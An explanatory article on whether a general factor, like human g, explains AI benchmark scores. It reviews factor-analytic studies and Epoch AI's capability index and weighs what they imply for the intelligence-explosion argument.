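# The general factor in AI capabilities and the argument for self-amplifying intelligence

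## What is a general factor, and why does it matter to self-improving AI?

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of what scores on many different tests have in common. Psychologists have studied one in human test results, called g, for more than a century. Researchers have recently looked for a similar factor in large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers measure these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks.

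The search bears on the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965 and the philosopher David Chalmers later restated. They argued that a machine that can design better machines than people can might start a series of ever more intelligent successors. Readers often take this argument to assume that intelligence is a single quantity, which a system can have more of and use to produce still more. A strong general factor looks like evidence for that assumption, but whether it is depends on what the factor measures, which is easiest to see from raw scores.

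*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports results for ten models on three tests. In Long HotPotQA, a model receives a question and its supporting passages one word per turn, then answers at the end. Task Interference measures how well a model handles a change of task partway through a conversation. ARC-AGI 2 consists of abstract visual puzzles, and four of the models have no score on it. The scores below are out of 100, and the models are ordered by their Long HotPotQA score.

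| Model | Long HotPotQA | Task Interference | ARC-AGI 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 93.6 | 95.8 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.2 | 96.2 | 31.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 94.8 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 | 87.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 91.6 | 94.0 | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.0 | 91.3 | – |
| GLM-4.6V | 86.2 | 93.8 | – |
| o4-Mini | 80.2 | 93.3 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 46.1 | 78.8 | 5.3 |
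| GLM-4.5V | 27.1 | 63.5 | – |

The tests differ in difficulty and spread, so we first standardise the scores by subtracting each test's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every test then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between two tests, written r, is the product of a model's two standardised scores, averaged across all models. It equals 1 when the standardised scores match exactly, 0 when there is no linear relation between them, and −1 when they are exact opposites.

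The correlation (r) between the first two columns is 0.94, but among the eight models other than Grok 4 Fast and GLM-4.5V, which did badly on both tests, it is only 0.07. A correlation therefore depends on which models are included as well as which tests are compared, and a few very weak models can raise it a lot. ARC-AGI 2 correlates at 0.32 with Long HotPotQA and at 0.46 with Task Interference, but only six models have the scores needed, which is far too few to rely on.

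All three correlations are positive. When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, the set shows a positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives a much larger example, using scores for 591 models on 12 tests. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.73. Human cognitive tests also show a positive manifold, with a typical mean correlation of 0.45 to 0.50.

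### Spearman's inference

A positive manifold means that scores on every pair of tests are positively correlated. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman argued in *General Intelligence* that such correlations come from a single common source.

Part of Spearman's evidence came from a preparatory school, where he had the children's rankings in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and tested how finely they could tell musical tones apart. All 15 correlations between pairs of these six measures were positive. The measures also ranked in much the same order whichever one they were correlated with. For example, classics correlated more strongly than mathematics did with each of the other four.

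A simple model would explain the order. Suppose a pupil's standardised score on test i is the sum of two parts:

score on test i = aᵢ × g + a part specific to test i

Here g is the pupil's level on something common to all the tests, aᵢ is the weight of g in test i, and the specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with one another. The correlation between tests i and j must then be aᵢ × aⱼ. So dividing a subject's correlation with classics by its correlation with mathematics should give the same ratio for every other subject. In Spearman's figures, the ratio is 1.24 for French (0.83 divided by 0.67), 1.22 for English and 1.24 for music, but 1.47 for telling tones apart. The fit is good but not perfect, and the sample was 33 children.

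Spearman's second argument came from a village school, where he tested children's discrimination of pitch, light and weight, and three people graded the same children's intelligence. On average, the sensory tests correlated with one another at only 0.25, the intelligence gradings with one another at 0.55, and the tests with the gradings at 0.38. Spearman divided 0.38 by the square root of 0.25 × 0.55. The result should be 1 if what the sensory tests have in common is the same as what the intelligence gradings have in common, and he got almost exactly 1. He repeated the calculation on twelve other pairs of groups and found an average of 1.00.

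Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate only because each draws, to its own degree, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allow for more than one function. He left the nature of the function outside the scope of his work, and he reported a case where one source was not enough. Two Latin exercises and two French exercises gave 0.86 instead of 1, so each language had something of its own beyond the general part. A single common cause would produce the pattern he found, but so would other arrangements, and later theorists have proposed several.

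### Factor analysis and principal components

Factor analysis is the general method for fitting models like Spearman's. The weight aᵢ is called the test's loading. With one factor and standardised scores, the loading is the correlation between the test and the factor, and its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. Studies report the average of the squared loadings across tests as explained variance.

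Haznitrama and colleagues fitted a single factor to the scores of 156 AI models on ten benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has the highest loading, 0.943. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, has the lowest, 0.768. Squaring the loadings shows that the factor accounts for 89% of the variance in GPQA Diamond scores, 59% in Humanity's Last Exam scores, and 75% on average across all ten benchmarks. The one-factor model implies a correlation of 0.943 × 0.768, or 0.72, between GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

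Principal component analysis, which needs no theory of where scores come from, finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. Dividing that eigenvalue by the number of tests gives the share of variance that the component accounts for.

Factor analysis and principal component analysis often rank models similarly, and people use their names loosely, but they treat variance differently. A common factor accounts for the correlations between tests and excludes anything specific to one test, including measurement error. A principal component is a sum of the scores themselves, including their specific parts and errors, so the share of variance it explains always includes some that the tests do not have in common.

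The word "loading" can mean either a test's weight in a component or its correlation with that component. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied principal component analysis to five benchmarks and 19 models. The first component explained 90% of the variance, with listed loadings of 0.44 to 0.46. These are weights, so they can't be compared directly with 0.943. Five equal weights whose squares add up to 1 are each 0.447, whether the tests correlate at 0.9 or at 0.1. Multiplying a weight by the square root of the component's eigenvalue (4.50) converts it to a correlation with the component, which gives 0.93 to 0.98 for these benchmarks.

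### The same tests, two percentages

The difference between the two methods' results is easy to work out in an idealised case with k tests, where every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r.

No test stands out, so the first principal component gives each the same weight, 1/√k. The variance of the sum is 1/k times the total of all entries in the correlation table. That table has k entries of 1 (each test with itself) and k(k−1) entries of r, so the variance is 1 + (k−1)r. The total variance of k standardised tests is k. The component's share is therefore

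(1 + (k−1)r) / k

For a common factor, all loadings must be equal and the product of any two must be r, so each loading is √r. Each squared loading is r, so the factor's share of the variance is also r. The principal component's share is larger by (1−r)/k.

| Number of tests | Correlation between tests | First principal component | Common factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.73 | 75% | 73% |
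| 12 | 0.47 | 51% | 47% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 80% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 60% | 47% |

Ilić and Gignac found a mean correlation of 0.73 for language models, and 0.47 is within the usual human range. The choice of method changes the result by only a few points with twelve tests, but by much more with four. At r = 0.47, the first component accounts for 60% of the variance in four tests, nine points more than in twelve equally correlated tests. Even if four tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for 25% of the variance, while a common factor would account for none.

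The gap can be wider in real data, because real correlations are unequal and analysts often fit more than one factor. Ilić and Gignac's general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance in their 12 tests. The first principal component of the same correlations would account for at least 75%, since an equally weighted sum of the tests accounts for that much and the first component by definition accounts for no less. Krakauer compares his own 90% with their 66%, but part of that difference comes from the method rather than the choice of models or benchmarks.

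### How many factors, and how general?

Some component always comes out largest, even in random numbers. In parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, researchers generate many random data sets with as many models and tests as the real one, and keep only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold set by the random data. The software package *hornpa* does this for both components and common factors. Krakauer made his random sets by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models. With 19 models and five benchmarks, one shuffle in twenty gave a first eigenvalue above 2.06, or 41% of the variance. His real first eigenvalue was 4.50, far above that threshold, but his second was 0.35, well below its threshold of 1.48, so he kept one component. Ilić and Gignac cite an estimate that parallel analysis picks the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases.

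In their own data, parallel analysis indicated one factor, but a single-factor model fitted the correlations badly because some tests had more in common than a general factor could explain. They then used a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a narrower group factor that is uncorrelated with the general one. Their group factor covered the tests of knowledge and reading. Loadings averaged 0.81 on the general factor and 0.50 on the group factor.

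Omega hierarchical, another common measure, is the share of the variance in the total score across all tests that comes from the general factor. Ilić and Gignac obtained 0.94, although the same factor explains only 65.6% of the variance in the separate tests. The share is higher for the total score because the parts specific to each test tend to cancel when scores are added, while the general part accumulates. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, omega hierarchical is kr / (1 + (k−1)r). Twelve tests that correlate at 0.47 already give 0.91, although the factor explains less than half of the variance in any one of them. A high value therefore means that the total score is a good measure of the general factor, but the individual tests can still differ considerably.

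### The question at stake

Even if one factor explained nearly all the variance on every benchmark, that would not show that intelligence is a single quantity which a system could apply to increasing itself. The factor describes how existing models differ from one another, while the premise is about what happens when one system's level rises and that system works on its successor. The factor would support the premise only if it reflected a real capacity. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a regularity in scores, from psychological g, a capacity that causes them. A developer, or a model doing a developer's job, would also have to be able to increase that capacity, and more of it would have to mean more skill at building AI systems. All of this may hold for language models, but correlations between benchmark scores, however high, contain no information about what happens when a model works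 on the next one.

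## Which studies find one strong general factor?

Several research groups have found one dominant factor in tables of benchmark results. They report that it explains between 66% and 95% of the variance, but the models, tests and methods they used differ too much to compare the figures directly.

### One exam and 1,232 models

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face published scores for openly available models. The models had scores on 60 subtests, of which 57 were subjects within MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with topics from marketing to virology. The other three were ARC Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a short passage) and TruthfulQA (questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions). Guessing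 scores about 25% on most of the subtests, so Ilić kept only those on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more. He reports keeping 22, though his table lists 23.

These subtests correlated at 0.84 on average. Ilić used common factor analysis, and a single factor accounted for 85.4% of the variance. Adding a second factor raised the total only to 87%. Parallel analysis suggested two factors, but he dropped the second because it was the main factor for TruthfulQA alone and correlated at 0.8 with the first. He then repeated the analysis on 88 models and ten language tasks from GLUE, an older collection of tests. The mean correlation was again 0.84, and one factor explained 85% of the variance.

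Ilić also checked whether a different choice of subtests would give a different factor. He drew 20 subtests at random, divided them into two sets of ten, extracted a factor from each set and correlated the models' scores on the two factors. The mean correlation over 100 repetitions was 0.99. But 57 of the 60 subtests came from MMLU, so the check mostly shows that different sets of MMLU subjects rank models in nearly the same order. Ilić had expected to find narrower factors below the general one and found none, which is unsurprising when nearly all the questions come from one exam in one format.

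### A planned model that failed

Ilić and Gignac tested a more specific hypothesis, that their 12 tests would reflect four abilities and that these abilities would in turn reflect a general factor. The four abilities, each measured by three tests, were fluid reasoning, domain knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. They came from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a standard classification of human cognitive abilities. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 AI models, discarded those too similar to others, and kept 591.

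This model failed because the estimated variance left over after removing the general factor was negative for two of the four abilities. That is impossible, since it would mean the general factor explained more than all of the variation in those abilities.

The correlations may explain why the human categories did not fit. Ilić and Gignac had classed HellaSwag as a reasoning test, but it correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests. It correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, a reading test in which a model chooses which of two words fills a gap in a sentence. The other two reasoning tests consisted of mathematical problems, and they correlated more strongly with a test of mathematical knowledge (0.73 and 0.80) than with each other (0.62).

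Ilić and Gignac then explored the data, starting with the single-factor model that had fitted badly. Its Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) was 0.814, below the 0.950 they required. The TLI compares a model's fit with that of a baseline in which all the tests are uncorrelated. A two-factor model scored 0.870, still well short, and its factors correlated at 0.78. HellaSwag loaded at 1.07 on one of them, which they took as a sign that the solution was unstable.

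They turned to the bifactor model only after this. They also let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what its general and group factors explained. They chose two of the pairs, HellaSwag with WinoGrande and European with US history, because those correlations were so high. They added the third, two sets of school mathematics questions, after the fitted model's diagnostics pointed to it. The TLI rose to 0.977. One of their four measures of fit still missed its threshold (0.089, against a limit of 0.08), but they accepted the model because another measure was very good and because simulations had shown that the failing one was oversensitive to this kind of misfit.

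Fitting a model this way is common, but it weakens the evidence for that particular structure. Only new data can show whether revisions made to fit one dataset captured something real, and the later studies below did not test this structure. The evidence for a strong general dimension is much more secure because it doesn't depend on the revisions. All 66 correlations were positive before Ilić and Gignac fitted anything. The exact share of 65.6% does depend on the revisions, because the bifactor model attributes some of what the knowledge and reading tests have in common to the group factor, while a one-factor model would have to attribute it to the general factor or leave it unexplained.

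The choice of tests matters here too. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, and the three composites of knowledge questions correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, so they were almost the same test. Long tests also raise correlations, because random error tends to cancel out over hundreds of questions. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the mean correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63.

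### Ability or achievement?

Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability". They avoided "artificial general intelligence" partly because their tests were essentially verbal and mathematical and did not measure spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed.

They also doubted whether benchmark scores measure intelligence at all. Gignac and Eva Szodorai had argued earlier in 2024 that a test of intelligence has to pose novel problems. A language model trains on enormous amounts of text that may include the facts and methods needed for a test, and sometimes questions very similar to those on it. A high score may therefore reflect achievement rather than intelligence, like the score of a pupil who has studied hard for an exam.

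In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that a computer should take a new set of IQ tests without any data or algorithms supplied specifically for them. Ilić and Gignac thought language models might already meet this standard to some extent, since developers know they should not train on the benchmarks. But they cited evidence that models generalise inconsistently and make errors most people would avoid, and they left the question open.

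Correlations can't settle whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, because either would produce positive correlations among all the tests. If some developers train their models on more and better material in every subject, those models will do better on every test. The distinction matters a lot for the premise about self-improvement, because a system that designs its successor has to solve problems whose answers are in nobody's training data. A factor of achievement may not predict well how such a system would do.

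### Newer models and harder tests

The factor analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, from March 2026, is a better test of generality because its ten benchmarks come from different developers and include competition mathematics, scientific programming, reading long documents, following precise instructions, and practical tasks done through a computer's command line. The scores for its 156 models came from the company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, and the command-line benchmark had a loading of 0.834 on it, slightly above the 0.825 of MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

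Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people into a new set called NeuroCognition, which they left out of the factor analysis. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a model works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and fills in the missing cell. In Spatial Working Memory, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes needlessly. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Ten models took all three tests, and their overall scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks (the ten from the factor analysis and one with images).

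The picture version of Raven's test, however, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Qwen3 VL 235B solved 49% of the picture problems and GPT-5 only 28%, while two Grok models scored 10%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. People average 81%. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that their tests measure some abilities that the general factor doesn't capture.

That may be right, but ten models are too few to establish it. With ten cases, the usual 95% confidence interval is about −0.57 to 0.68 for a correlation of 0.09, and about 0.50 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.86. The overall result therefore supports at least a moderate correlation with the general factor, but the picture test could have almost any correlation with it except a very strong one.

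### The Danish replication

Most of this evidence comes from tests in English. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, tested 83 models on eight tasks in Danish, including answering citizenship test questions, summarizing news articles and replying to social media posts. The first principal component explained 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis again indicated one factor. The researchers also asked Danish speakers which answers they preferred from 18 of the models, and the ranking based on these preferences correlated at about 0.8 with the ranking from the tests.

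The 95% in the abstract is the first factor's share of the variance that the factors explain. Holm and colleagues calculated it by dividing the first factor's eigenvalue, 5.9, by the sum of the factor eigenvalues, 5.9 + 0.3. The total variance is 8 for eight tests, so the first factor accounts for 74% of it, similar to the principal component's share.

With that corrected, the studies compare as follows.

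| Study | Models | Tests | General dimension | Share of variance | Factors by parallel analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić, leaderboard | 1,232 | 23 | Common factor | 85% | 2 |
| Ilić, GLUE | 88 | 10 | Common factor | 85% | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor of a bifactor model | 66% | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Common factor | 75% | 1 |
| Holm and colleagues | 83 | 8 | First principal component | 75% | 1 |
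| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First principal component | 90% | 1 |

Holm and colleagues also reanalysed four other sets of leaderboard results, and parallel analysis suggested two factors in every one, so a single factor may be less common than the table suggests. The first factor was always much larger than the second.

### Epoch AI's correlations

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collects results on many benchmarks. It calculated the correlation between every pair in a selected set, without using a factor model. It used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two benchmarks and ignore the gaps between their scores. This suits benchmark scores, which often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as models near the maximum.

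The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones, so a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. (One paragraph of the page gives these two figures in reverse order. The page also gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.)

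Few models have scores on all the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about one time in nine. The median is steadier than any single correlation because it summarises over a hundred pairs, but many pairs share models, so they aren't independent evidence. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks whose models were released over many years will correlate more strongly.

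### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

These correlations are Epoch AI's reason for publishing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. The practical problem is that old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new ones too hard for old models, so no single test can compare the two. Ho and colleagues link the tests through the models that took several of them, with this formula:

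score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly the predicted score rises as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty.

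Doubling every C and D and halving every slope would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would adding the same amount to every C and D. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale they put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so the predicted WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%. The same gap in capability can produce a much larger gap in scores on another benchmark. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 2.4 and a slope of 4, the predicted scores would be 4% for GPT-4 and 73% for GPT-5.

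The fitting procedure searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The formula has only one C for each model, so the procedure gives every model a single capability score whatever the data look like. Even if skill at coding and skill at vision were completely unrelated, each model would still receive one number, a compromise between the two. The existence of the ECI is therefore not evidence that capability has one dimension. Ho and colleagues write that the assumption of a single dimension is "of course not the case" and that they adopted it for simplicity.

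The evidence is how well the formula fits the scores. Its predictions explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The formula was fitted to these same scores, so the figures somewhat overstate its accuracy. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. A principal component analysis of nearly the same data, discussed in the next section, found a second dimension with a similar pattern.

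A comparison with results from outside the fitted data is more encouraging. The research organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Ho and colleagues fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from capability, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and tested it on the rest. They report an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounts for 85% of the variance. The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. A single number per model is therefore quite informative about performance on other tasks, though time horizons and capability scores have both risen steadily over the years, which strengthens the correlation between them.

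### Current values, and what the distances mean

The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a new fitting method, which treats each score as a draw from a Beta distribution, a distribution that covers only values between 0 and 1. The assumed scatter is widest for scores near 50% and narrows towards either end. Each model still has a single capability value, estimated with a range of uncertainty.

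Epoch AI rescales the results linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 150. The values below for GPT-4 and o1 come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the value for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on that model.

| Model | Released | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
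| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out that a score of 167 means nothing by itself. Differences between scores are supposed to be comparable, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If so, the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is nearly as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

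The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this reading. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the size of a step also comes from modelling assumptions, so that going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The formula bears this out. Replace every capability C with e^C and every difficulty D with e^D, and call the new values C′ and D′. The formula

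score = 1 / (1 + (D′ / C′)^α)

then predicts exactly the same scores as before. The models keep their order, but equal steps on the old scale become equal multiples on the new one. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate is that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly a straight line. On the other scale, the same benchmark results would show exponential growth.

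## Which studies find several abilities?

Two models can get the same score on an index like the ECI even if one is better at coding and the other at mathematics. Several research groups have looked for such differences and concluded that language models have more than one ability. But in the studies that allow these abilities to correlate, they usually do, so the results conflict less with those in the last section than they seem to.

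### Three factors in 29 models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of test results. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive, with a mean of 0.56. The Hull method, which weighs a factor model's fit against its complexity, suggested three factors. The researchers named them comprehension (such as answering questions about a passage), language modelling (predicting the next piece of ordinary text) and reasoning (such as mathematical problems and abstract patterns). Together they explained 82% of the variance.

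The three-factor model nevertheless reproduced the correlations poorly. Its comparative fit index (CFI), which like the TLI uses uncorrelated tests as a baseline, was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below about 0.10, was 0.26. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so few AI models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples. This produced much the same groups of tasks, so the groups don't depend on the method, though they may still depend on those 29 AI models.

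The reasoning factor mostly describes how two models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, differed from the rest. They scored 3.11 and 3.58 on it, where the average is 0 and the standard deviation about 1, and no other model scored above 1.04. These two models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. The names of the factors are also debatable. Judging whether online comments are toxic has a loading of 0.83 on "reasoning", while Dyck, a deductive reasoning task, has only 0.28.

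### Room for a general factor

Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, and those two correlated at 0.22 with each other. Spearman's model can be applied to correlations between factors as well as between tests. If a single general factor accounts for these correlations, the correlation between any two of the abilities is the product of their loadings on it. The squared loading of comprehension is then 0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22, or almost exactly 1. Reasoning has a loading of 0.51 and language modelling 0.43.

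These data are not enough to establish this reading, on which comprehension is itself the general factor. Three positive correlations always yield three loadings, whether or not a general factor exists. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.22 runs from −0.14 to 0.53, and a true value of 0.30 would lower the loading of comprehension to 0.85. The three factors are therefore consistent with a general factor but provide little evidence of its strength.

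### Abilities that move in different directions

A better argument for several abilities comes from instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions. Burnell and colleagues found that the tuning correlated at −0.50 with language modelling and at +0.44 with reasoning. If the tuning lowered the first and raised the second, the models must have at least two abilities, because a single ability can't rise and fall at once.

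Their factor scores can be compared more closely because the dataset includes tuned and untuned models of the same size from the same company. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Company and size (billions of parameters) | Language modelling, untuned | Language modelling, tuned | Reasoning, untuned | Reasoning, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2.7 | −0.51 | −4.00 | −0.57 | −0.54 |
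| Cohere, 6.1 | −0.30 | −0.61 | −0.55 | −0.43 |
| OpenAI, 6.7 | −0.14 | −1.65 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| OpenAI, 13 | 0.10 | −0.99 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Cohere, 52 | −0.02 | −0.46 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI, 175 | 0.13 | 0.47 | −0.02 | 3.58 |

Five of the six tuned models were worse at language modelling, but only the two largest were clearly better at reasoning. The largest was better at both, so only the second largest, Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model, shows a clear trade-off. The models in a pair may also differ in more than their tuning.

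*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also found that instruction tuning had uneven effects, in a much larger dataset of over 4,000 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The study separated a general factor from what was specific to each of six benchmarks, accounting for model size and who had submitted each model. Instruction-tuned models did better on the part specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and worse on the part specific to MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. The IFEval result was very stable across the analyses, but the MuSR result was much less so. In Burnell and colleagues' data, tuning was associated with better reasoning, so the two studies agree that its effects are uneven but disagree about which abilities benefit.

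### How researchers choose the number

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They chose that number using Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many factors in a dataset of this shape, a problem that parallel analysis was designed to correct. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would produce about 18 eigenvalues above 1.

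All eight factors reappeared when Maimon and colleagues left out 30% of the models at random, so they are not just noise. But some are weak. The highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so that factor explains at most 14% of the variance in any task with a positive loading on it. Because the researchers required the factors to be uncorrelated, a general factor could not appear as a correlation between them, and its influence would instead be spread over the loadings.

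They compared their results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Among 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores correlated at 0.73 with the Arena ratings. A plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly, at about 0.86.

Other researchers set the number of abilities in advance. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) models four correlated abilities, each tied to a benchmark chosen to represent a distinct skill. Mathematical ability depended more on the amount of training data, and common-sense reasoning more on the size of the model. This finding is more useful than the number four because it suggests that different resources improve different abilities.

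Smaller groupings can also appear beneath a dominant factor. After removing the general component from five benchmarks, Krakauer found a reasoning cluster and an "execution" cluster of simpler mathematics and coding, with correlations between the clusters as low as −0.80. Some of that negative correlation comes from the method itself. Removing a component with roughly equal weights makes the five residual scores sum to nearly zero, so they must correlate at about −0.25 on average.

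### Is the general factor only model size?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for the size of the model. Construct validity means that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns compared three ways of getting from benchmark scores to abilities:

- A latent factor model is ordinary factor analysis, with no information about model size.
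- An observational scaling law uses principal components as the abilities and predicts scores on other tasks from them with an S-shaped curve.
- Kearns's own "structured capabilities model" starts from factor analysis but makes the factors depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also uses an S-shaped curve.

Kearns analyzed data from 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The mean correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and parallel analysis suggested five factors. In an ordinary latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all five. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor in the ordinary model was illusory.

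Kearns's other results don't support this. He also fitted a latent factor model with the S-shaped curve but without model size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the dominant factor split because of the curve, not because the model took size into account. When he removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the mean correlation fell only to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the variance across the 19 subtasks. Size explains part of the general dimension, but a large part remains.

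Kearns then tested how well the structured model predicted scores. He withheld one subtask at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld subtask to learn how it related to those abilities, then predicted the highest 20%. The structured model had the lowest average squared error, 1.156, against 1.473 for the observational scaling law and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. It won on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but its advantage over the observational scaling law was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One subtask, on the order of events in time, accounts for 70% of the difference between these two methods' average errors.

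The poor result for size alone is more informative, because it shows that models' scores on other tasks contain a lot of information about their abilities that the number of parameters doesn't. But the test can't show whether one ability or several would predict best, because Kearns gave both leading methods five dimensions. He did not include the ordinary latent factor model.

### Epoch AI's second component

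Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI. The first component explains about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive, and the 12 largest range only from 0.19 to 0.30, so the component is close to a plain average.

The second component is borderline in a parallel analysis. It has positive weights on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, in which a model carries out many steps by itself. It has negative weights on tests of video and visual understanding and on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. The pattern is consistent with the choices of particular companies, and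 Epoch AI takes it as slight evidence that developers have to work on different abilities separately.

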